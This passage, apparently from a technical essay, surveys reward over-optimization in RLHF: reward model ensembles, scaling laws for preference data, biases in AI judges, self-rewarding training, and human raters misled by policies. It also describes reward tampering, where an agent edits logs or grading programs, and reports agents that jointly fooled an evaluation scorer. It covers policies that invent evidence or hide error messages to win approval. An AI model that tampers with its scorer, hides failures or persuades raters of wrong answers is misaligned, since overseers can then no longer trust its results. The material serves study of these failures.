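with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level by about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their policies could travel further before getting worse. A stronger KL penalty did not improve the curve in these experiments. It only halted the policy at an earlier point, much as stopping the run sooner would have done.

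The researchers attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. An over-optimized policy also scores well on new prompts, but the score no longer measures what the developer wanted.

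Training against a flawed reward model does not necessarily make a policy worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks outputs correctly, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one. The damage depends on which outputs the reward model overrates and whether the policy can find them.

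Developers can make such outputs harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels from different random starting points and used the lowest of the five scores as the reward. Together with a KL penalty of 0.01, this prevented over-optimization in their set-up, even when they deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The method works when the five models make different mistakes, so it offers little protection against a bias in the labels, which all five learn. Retraining the reward model on new labels also slows the decline, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports diminishing gains.

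More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the quality of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. Labels carry no information about responses outside the comparisons, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The best of that many draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of log M. A limit K on the KL divergence imposes a similar ceiling, so the achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

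$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference policy brings no more benefit and risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues tested this by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The best achievable gain closely followed the predicted curve, which rises with the square root of log M and so grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. A curve in log M fitted almost as well in several settings, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The researchers selected or reweighted stored responses and did not train a policy, so their experiments don't show whether the law holds in a full training run.

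A reward model's accuracy on stored examples is also a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to choose the better of two stories, froze them, and used them to train policies for creative writing. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories, the frozen model picked one, and the policy was trained on that choice with the DPO loss. Some of the reward models reasoned in writing before choosing, and others answered at once. The reasoning models agreed more often with a larger gold model on stories written by people. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the models that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from that gold model.

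In one run against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning reward model, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy trained against an untrained version of the reward model had a rating of 542. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of reward model were also trained differently. The gold model is also fallible. It matched the preferences implied by Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Still, Raychev and colleagues show that over-optimization remains a problem with recent reward models and can erase the benefit of training them.

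In all of these experiments, the gold model defines the right answer, so its ratings cannot be mistaken. This limits what the experiments can show about influence over human raters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second source of over-optimization, which is that people may choose outputs that only appear to give them what they want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

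### People misled with nobody in the loop

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that second possibility with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). In the other task, the policy wrote programs to solve problems from APPS. Each problem had about 34 unit tests, each of which ran the program on one input and checked the result. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

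For the reading task, the researchers trained separate policies against two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem. They used two tests because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

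Both policies had 7 billion parameters and trained with PPO. After training, 35 evaluators hired online judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Correctness barely improved, but approval rose in all three cases. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

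| Reward during training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two unit tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard with the later versions. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the reading policy, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The reading policy had learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming policy wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that tended to pass simple tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

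The policy's outputs changed the evaluators' judgements, but those judgements never affected its reward. The graphical criterion therefore correctly finds no incentive to control the evaluators. Even so, the evaluators were harder to inform and easier to fool after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to the scorer having inherited the shortcuts people use to judge complex work, so outputs that exploit those shortcuts work on both the scorer and people. This is clearest in the programming case, where evaluators checked programs with a few simple tests and the researchers also built the reward from a few simple tests. The policy learned to pass such tests. The effect on the evaluators is a side effect in the sense described earlier.

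A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, correctness rose and the false-positive rate increased far less. The difference therefore came mostly from what the scorer rewarded, not from PPO alone.

### How well the result stands up

The most serious challenge concerns the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found two faults. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy received only the first part of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have distinguished correct answers from incorrect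 ones. In their rerun of the original set-up, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and they let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training against the general reward model, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they restored the missing-passage faults but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the experiment with the task-specific reward model.

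The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, that many developers shorten long texts and that hiding the passage imitates a rater with no time to check it. This defence is only partly convincing, because the human evaluators in the study had the passage and the reward model did not. Some of the reward model's weakness therefore came from the engineering rather than from people.

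The critique greatly weakens the reading results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It weakens the point about incentives less, because a policy still learned a style that misled people even though their verdicts had no effect on its reward. Given the critique, the likely cause in the reading task is a scorer that rewards plausible argument because it cannot check the facts, whether that weakness came from hurried raters or a programming error.

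The programming results are now the better evidence for inherited shortcuts, though they have faults too. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly 30% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics write in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The human sample was only ten students, nine of whom made more errors after RLHF (p = 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05).

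Evaluators worked under time pressure in both tasks, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the evaluators' skill. An expert with an afternoon might have caught many of the errors that a student missed in ten minutes. The policies were also small by current standards. A more capable policy would be wrong less often and so have fewer chances to mislead evaluators, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot. Neither the original study nor the critique measured which effect is larger.

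*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured harm more directly, by recording how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI assistant in a marketplace task. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with selective but true statements) did similar harm. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, while vague wording became less misleading. A regression like this cannot identify which part of the feedback taught the assistant to palter, but it shows that the harm includes poor decisions as well as mistaken ratings.

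## Can a policy affect an AI judge, or a scorer that is frozen only in name?

In the simplest arrangement, an AI judge has fixed parameters and instructions, receives only the prompt and the output, and keeps nothing between calls. It then has the same causal diagram as a frozen reward model, in which outputs can affect their own scores but not the scorer.

An AI judge reads the output alongside its own instructions and often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the wording of the output can change that reasoning. If the policy writes that it has double-checked its arithmetic, the judge may not check it itself. This claim doesn't affect later calls, because the judge starts each one from the same parameters and instructions. When a judge compares two answers in a single call, the wording of one may affect how it reads the other, but this effect also ends with the call.

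Training against such a judge rewards a policy for writing whatever the judge prefers, and the policy can over-optimize the judge as it can any fixed scorer. The resulting harm depends partly on how readily judges respond to features other than quality.

### How often irrelevant features sway a judge

Newer judges are less biased than older ones but still biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured susceptibility to 12 biases, including biases towards length, assertiveness and agreement with the user. On its overall measure, where lower is better, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.2, DeepSeek-R1 11.8 and Claude-3.7-Sonnet 10.2. The last two date from early 2025, so the figures do not cover the strongest judges now available.

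*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a similar pattern in eight judges. With answers padded with harmless filler, its measure of bias towards longer answers was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's. More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often, with a correlation of −0.957, though this comes from a single dataset.

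A policy can exploit only some of these biases. It controls how long its answer is and how confident it sounds, so biases about length and confidence matter more for training than a bias about which answer appears first. The policy does not choose that order, and a developer can randomise it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which invented references and rich formatting swayed both language models and human judges. A policy that learns to exploit a bias that AI judges and people share may therefore also become better at misleading people, as happened in the programming experiment of Wen and colleagues.

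Using several judges or several reward models helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the statistical model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 81.6%.

These tests measure bias on answers that already exist. They don't show whether a policy will learn to exploit the bias during training, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a case in which it did not. The reward was the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers calibrated this estimate once, on answers from four other models, then froze the judge and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. They compared the reward with the answer key on all 25,600 of the policy's answers in each run.

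The judge's estimates differed from the true frequency of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for another judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the policy's answers grew longer without receiving higher rewards. A frozen judge can therefore stay accurate while the policy changes, at least with a small policy, a modest amount of training and questions that have definite answers.

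### When the policy is its own judge

Some pipelines use the policy itself as the scorer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a language model score its own outputs and trained it on the resulting preferences. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes a growing family of methods that rely on a model's own judgements. These methods are attractive because they need no human labels.

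Each update to such a policy also changes the scorer, because the two share the same parameters. The policy's outputs therefore influence the scorer's parameters through the update, and those parameters affect later rewards. The answer is yes on the first two tests but normally no on the third, because an output that happened to make the model a more lenient judge would earn no extra reward for doing so, though the leniency would still affect later training.

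*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical version in which the reward for an output is the log-probability that the current policy gives it. The policy's own probabilities, which are not a feedback node in plain DPO, are one here. Let π_t be the policy at the start of round t, and suppose that it also serves as the reference policy for that round. If training reaches the optimum derived earlier for DPO, the next policy is

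$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

If β = 1 and the policy gives a prompt's two possible answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The favoured answer rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. If the developer had kept scoring with the original policy's log-probabilities, the process would have been slower, and the favoured answer would have reached only 0.84 after three rounds. The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct, so this training helps when the model already favours the right answer and entrenches the error when it does not.

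Zhou tested explicit verdicts instead. Qwen3 models answered problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions, and then judged, without seeing a solution, whether their own answers were correct. DPO trained each model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou checked the answers against an answer key that was not used in the judging or the training. Zhou also restricted the models' reasoning to keep their accuracy low, which left plenty of wrong answers to study.

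After two iterations, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%. Its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple formula. Let a be the policy's accuracy, p the share of answers that the judge accepts, f the share of wrong answers that it accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1 - a.$$

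Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. Training raised f and widened the gap to 0.735, close to the ceiling of 0.79. The ceiling is the share of answers that are wrong, so an accurate policy has less room to mislead its judge. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, their initial accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13.

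The acceptance rate could have risen because the judge became more lenient or because the errors became more convincing. To separate these explanations, Zhou kept a frozen copy of the original judge and gave it wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, the share it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The errors had become more convincing, so freezing the judge would probably not have prevented the problem.

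Other models that had played no part in the training also accepted more of these errors. The table shows what share of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers each judge accepted on the full set of test problems.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
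| Three model families, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

When Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact agreement with the answer key, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's excess acceptance hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO itself.

Having the judge commit to its own answer before it used the policy's answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Instructing the judge to redo the calculation had left the share at 71.9%. A judge that commits first accepts a wrong answer only if it has independently made the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes its own mistakes, about 7% of the time here. When Zhou trained the policy on these verdicts, the judge continued to reject all wrong answers. The method suits problems with one final answer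 that a program can compare exactly. It has no obvious equivalent for essays or advice, where good answers differ.

### Memory and replacement

A judge can also change while its parameters stay the same. If it keeps notes on past outputs, or the developer adds some of its recent verdicts to its instructions as examples, the score of a new output also depends on that stored text. If a generous verdict on one flattering answer becomes an example, later flattering answers may score higher. For the question of influence, the scorer is everything that helps determine a score, including the parameters, the instructions, any stored text and the program that runs the judge.

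Developers may also replace or retrain the judge between rounds. An update they make on their own schedule does not count as the policy's influence, but retraining the judge on verdicts about the policy's outputs can count.

One way to detect such changes is to score the same outputs again later. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure for judges that apply a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Let s_t(c, x, y) be the score that output y to prompt x receives on criterion c at training step t. The drift since the start is

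$$\mathrm{Drift}(c,t) = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(s_t(c,x,y),\, s_0(c,x,y)\big).$$

The survey suggests that developers regenerate the rubric or bring in human reviewers when the correlation falls too far. It also recommends checking the scores against a fixed judge or human annotations.

This measure misses two of the problems described above. Correlation ignores a uniform shift, so a judge that began scoring every output one point higher would show no drift, even if it now accepted more of them. A frozen judge that always gives the same output the same score also has zero drift, yet Zhou's frozen judge accepted many more wrong answers once the policy had learned to write convincing ones. To detect this problem, a developer needs a trusted check on the policy's newest outputs.

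### When an agent can reach the scorer

Freezing a scorer's parameters offers little protection if the policy can access the software that computes or records the score. A policy that only writes text rarely has this access. But an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, may work on a computer that also holds the tests, the grading program or the file that stores the result.

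*REALab* gives an example in a simulated physical world, where the distance between two blocks represents the agent's reward. The feedback provider, a program with access to the true reward, sets this distance by moving one block, called the offset block, relative to the original position of the other, the base block. The agent can push both blocks, and it receives the actual distance between them as its reward.

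Suppose the true reward is 2 and the base block starts at position 0, so the program places the offset block at position 2. If the agent pushes the offset block to position 5, it receives a reward of 5 until the program next sets the distance, so only one reading is corrupted. If the agent instead pushes the base block back to position −3, the program keeps placing the offset block at position 2 and the agent keeps receiving 5, so every later reading is corrupted. Neither push changes the program, which computes the correct reward throughout.

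Everitt and colleagues formalise such cases in their paper on reward tampering. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step t, the world is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and the agent tries to maximise the total. The standard model assumes that this function is correct and that the agent cannot influence it.

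The modified model has two versions of the reward function. One has parameters Θ* and expresses what the designer intends. The other is the function actually in use at step t, with parameters Θ_t. The agent receives the second reward below, though the designer cares about the first:

$$R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta^*), \qquad R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

The next parameters, Θ_{t+1}, can depend on the current parameters, the designer's intention, the state and the agent's action. In the diagram, the action can therefore affect the reward through the parameters, as well as through the state as intended.

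Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. If D_t diamonds and K_t rocks are in the area at step t, the reward is

$$R_t = \theta_{\mathrm{diamond},t}\,D_t + \theta_{\mathrm{rock},t}\,K_t.$$

The designer wants diamonds, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with these values reversed. Visiting the square where the user stands corrects them. Each value also has its own square, and stepping on it switches that value between +1 and −1.

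Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. After visiting the user, the agent can earn at most 1 per step, by pushing in only the diamond. If it avoids the user and keeps the mistaken values, it can earn 2 per step by pushing in both rocks. It does best by stepping on the diamond square, which makes both values +1, and then pushing in all three objects. It then receives 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

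Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, even though the agent leaves the values unchanged, because the designer expected a correction and the agent's route prevented it. Whether an action is tampering therefore depends on what the designer assumed would happen and on which parts of the world make up the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering and distinguish it from tampering with the function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Certain squares add a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The reward function still works as written, but it receives false information.

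An agent that edits a log to make a failed test look successful has tampered with the judge's input. If it edits the grading program to pass every submission, it has tampered with the reward function. Both differ from exploiting an existing error in the reward function, such as a judge's preference for long answers. When a policy writes longer answers to exploit that preference, a text-only judge still reads the output that the developer wants it to assess.

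Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the evaluation's automated scorer.

Training can reinforce such behaviour more directly than it reinforces influence over a rater's standards. An agent may take hundreds of actions before it receives one score. If an early action corrupts the scorer and raises that score, the update commonly reinforces that action along with the rest of the attempt. If the corruption persists and raises the scores of later attempts, their updates reinforce whatever the agent did in those attempts. A way to corrupt the scorer has no effect on training until the agent uses it in an attempt.

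Evidence from training suggests that an agent can learn behavior that could lead to tampering well before it controls its scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible for the July incident. Attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code, inspect system settings and probe the limits of tools became more common during the run, and training then reinforced them. Looking for evaluation code is not yet tampering, but an agent that has learned to look for it is more likely to find a way to change it.

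Developers can put the grading program on a separate computer and run it only after the agent has finished. This protects the reward function but not necessarily its inputs, because the program still examines files or other traces that the agent may have altered. A judge with tools can instead inspect the result directly, for example by rerunning the tests. The judge's evidence then includes the state the agent left behind as well as the agent's own account of its work.

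A judge may find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict if its instructions contain a misleading statement. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with tools assessed the transfer of 200 rows of data to a new database, and both confirmed that every row had arrived. One judge's instructions also included a false preliminary assessment, presented as an expert's. That judge failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. The researchers supplied the false assessment, so the example doesn't show that a policy would learn to produce one.

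## What can a policy influence when people rate its fresh outputs?

When people rate what the current policy has just written, its outputs can change the labels that train it. Neither fixed preference data nor a frozen reward model allows this within a round. The route runs through a person:

$$\text{output} \to \text{rater's belief about it} \to \text{judgement} \to \text{label} \to \text{update}$$

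Raters judge an output by what they believe about it. A rater who believes that a program works will approve it whether or not it does, and the program affects that belief both by working and by looking as though it works.

When people rate fresh outputs, the rater's judgement lies on a directed path from the policy's decision to its reward. The graphical criterion therefore allows for an instrumental control incentive on that judgement, even if each rater sees only one output and never returns.

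Some proposals give the rater a helper, such as a second model that points out errors in a credible-looking summary. Ward and colleagues note that this may make the rater harder to mislead, but the policy's reward still depends on the rater's judgement. The policy also gains an incentive to deceive the helper. Another idea is to have someone other than the author of the prompt rate the answer, so that the person being flattered is not the judge. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is hardly practical for long conversations, because someone must choose between answers before the conversation can continue.

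### Where the rating goes

Developers can use a fresh rating in three ways, which differ in how directly the update credits an output for swaying its rater.

In the simplest setup, the policy-gradient update uses the rating directly as the reward, with 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. An answer that won approval by misleading someone is reinforced as much as one that deserved it. This setup meets all three tests for influence over the judgement.

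Alternatively, raters compare two fresh outputs and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. Under DPO, the policy can influence the labels unless the data are fixed. The derivation below shows what the DPO update reinforces when the outputs are fresh.

Finally, the ratings may be used only to train a reward model. The rating of an output is then never used in the policy's update on that output. It changes the reward model's parameters, which determine the scores of later outputs. If raters gave higher ratings because of a confident tone, the policy may be rewarded for confident outputs that no rater has seen.

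Large human datasets suit this slower use. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. Developers call such data "on-policy" if the outputs come from the current family of models, even when the policy has since changed. Meta collected data for Llama 2, an open-weight model, in 14 stages.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that DPO on fresh pairs and training against a refitted reward model produce identical policies in every round if both use all the comparisons so far and optimise exactly. This follows from the change of variables behind DPO. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the two can differ in practice.

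### The first update on a fresh pair

Suppose the current policy π is also the reference policy, as it is at the start of training. For a given prompt, the policy generates two outputs y₁ and y₂ independently, and a rater prefers y₁ with probability p(y₁ ≻ y₂). The gradient s(y) = ∇_θ log π_θ(y) is the direction that makes y more probable.

In the DPO update of Rafailov and colleagues, β σ(−margin) [s(y_w) − s(y_l)], the margin starts at zero, so the weight σ(0) is ½. The first update is therefore (β/2)[s(y₁) − s(y₂)] if the rater prefers y₁ and the exact opposite if not. Its average over the rater's possible choices is

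$$\beta\,\big(p(y_1 \succ y_2) - \tfrac12\big)\,\big[s(y_1) - s(y_2)\big].$$

Now average over pairs. Both outputs come from the same policy, so exchanging their names cannot change the average. The exchange reverses the sign of both factors, which means that the s(y₁) term and the s(y₂) term contribute equally. The expected update is thus

$$2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[\big(p(y_1 \succ y_2) - \tfrac12\big)\,s(y_1)\big].$$

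The ½ drops out because s(y) averages to zero under π (probabilities always sum to one, so they cannot all rise together). Let w(y) be the rate at which raters prefer y to the policy's other outputs, that is, the average of p(y ≻ y′) over y′ drawn from π. What remains is

$$2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,w(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big].$$

This is the policy-gradient update with w(y) as the reward, scaled by 2β. If an output wins more comparisons because it sways raters, w(y) is higher and the update makes that output more probable.

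Implementations treat the sampled pair as given data and pass no gradient through the sampling, and a human rater is not a differentiable function. Training can still teach the policy to exploit the rater's errors, because a policy gradient needs only outputs that received different rewards, not a model of how an output produces its reward. At this first step, a gradient through the sampling would add nothing, because the loss is log 2 on every pair the policy could have drawn.

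After the first step the ½ gives way to σ(m), where m is the policy's own margin for y₁ over y₂. The average update on a pair becomes

$$\beta\,\big(p(y_1 \succ y_2) - \sigma(m)\big)\,\big[s(y_1) - s(y_2)\big],$$

so the push on that pair continues until the preference implied by the policy's probabilities matches that of the raters. For IPO, the relative of DPO with a squared loss, the link to policy gradients holds throughout training. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, proved that the expected update on fresh pairs always points the same way as a policy gradient on the preference rate minus a KL penalty. The opponent in that calculation is a frozen copy of the current policy.

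### When the model cannot solve the task

Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers, 40% of plainly wrong ones and 70% of wrong answers that argue persuasively. Suppose also that the reward is the approval rate and the KL penalty β is 0.1. The formula for the best policy then multiplies the probability of a correct answer by e⁴, or about 55, and that of a persuasive wrong answer by e³, or about 20, both relative to a plainly wrong answer. The table shows the effect on a problem the model can often solve and on one it cannot solve at all.

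| Answer | Approval | Solvable problem, before → after | Unsolvable problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 50% → 92% | 0% → 0% |
| Plainly wrong | 40% | 40% → 1% | 90% → 31% |
| Persuasive but wrong | 70% | 10% → 7% | 10% → 69% |
| Average approval | | 63% → 79% | 43% → 61% |

On the solvable problem, correct answers eventually replace persuasive errors. The first updates still favour persuasive errors, because their 70% approval is above the initial average of 63%. They become less common only once the average passes 70%. On the unsolvable problem, no answer gets higher approval than the persuasive errors, so approval rises by 18 points while accuracy stays at zero. A developer who tracked only approval would see apparent progress on both problems.

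Stricter raters alone would not help. If they approved 50% of persuasive errors and 20% of plain ones, the gap would still be 30 points and training would still end with 69% persuasive answers. Training would stop favoring persuasive answers only if raters approved persuasive errors no more often than plain ones.

Comparisons also favour persuasive errors. If a rater prefers whichever answer they would approve, and tosses a coin when they would approve both or neither, a persuasive error beats a plain one 65% of the time. On the unsolvable problem, w(y) starts at 0.635 for persuasive answers and 0.485 for plain ones, so the first DPO step favours persuasive answers. Training settles when σ(m) reaches 0.65, with about 98% of the answers persuasive. The share is higher than 69% because DPO converts a 65% win rate into a reward difference of 0.62, while the difference in approval was 0.30.

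### Repeating the selection

If the reference policy generated the stored pairs, as in the standard DPO pipeline, they have the same distribution as fresh pairs would at the start of training, so the expected first update is the same.

From the second step on, raters of fresh outputs see what the changed policy produces, while training on fixed data reuses the old outputs. With unlimited data and raters who fit the Bradley-Terry model, this difference would not change the policy that training reaches. Calandriello and colleagues show that the usual RLHF optimum is a stationary point of DPO on fresh pairs as well as on fixed ones. But datasets are finite, and a persuasive trick that the reference policy uses once in 100,000 outputs will probably be missing from 10,000 stored pairs. If training makes the trick more common, raters of fresh outputs will eventually see it, and their approval can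 then reinforce it directly.

Fresh samples can also correct a policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a toy case in which DPO on fixed data settles on a mediocre policy, while DPO on fresh pairs keeps changing the policy and reaches a higher true reward.

Selection compounds if the developer also resets the reference policy to the latest policy in each round. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this for IPO. With fresh pairs and a refreshed reference, the policy after round t is

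$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,e^{\,w_t(y)/\beta},$$

where w_t(y) is the win rate against the policy of that round. In the unsolvable example, the win rate of persuasive answers exceeds that of plain ones by 0.15 whatever the mixture. With β = 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of a persuasive answer by e^0.3, or 1.35. Their share climbs from 10% to 69% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty. If the reference stays at the original policy, the share reaches 13% after one round and stays there.

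Chen and colleagues prove that the refreshed process ends with all the probability on one output when raters' preferences form a sufficiently consistent ranking. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come close if the penalty is weak. If preferences form a cycle, as when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy may circle indefinitely. Simulations on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, showed both patterns, and the analysis of DPO gave similar results. The tables had only four responses each and no language model was trained, so the simulations are better evidence for the mathematics than for how fast a real run would change. Concentration on one output is harmless, or even welcome, when that output is correct.

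### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far the approval rates have been assumptions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives misleading behaviour from the fact that raters often see only part of an agent's work. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually has not read the web pages the chatbot used.

In their model, an agent produces a sequence of states s with true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about which states lie behind it. The rater then compares sequences by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF, which assumes that the rater saw everything, learns the apparent value

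$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big].$$

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are invented. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −1, and a hidden failure −3, because the user must later find out what went wrong. Doing nothing is worth 0, and half of all attempts fail. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the empty log appears to be worth −0.3.

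An agent that leaves errors visible averages 2.5, and the rater's estimate matches. An agent that hides errors averages only 1.5, but the rater estimates 2.85, so RLHF favors hiding. This changes once the rater's suspicion exceeds one third, because an empty log then looks worse than an error message.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly optimal policy, it makes the rater overestimate more on average and also looks better to the rater. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy reduces the rater's underestimation but does worse at the task. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and a suspicious rater takes silence for inaction, the agent may print a long log that the rater dislikes, just to prove that it did the work.

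Their main theorem states that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, the former must show at least one of these failures. The proof is short. Let J be a policy's average true value, J_obs its average apparent value, and E⁺ and E⁻ its average overestimation and underestimation. By definition,

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}.$$

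The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal one but a lower J. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ lower, which is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a requirement that the error in the policy's favour be at least as large as its loss in true value. In the installation example, the hiding agent loses 1 in true value and gains 1.35 from the error.

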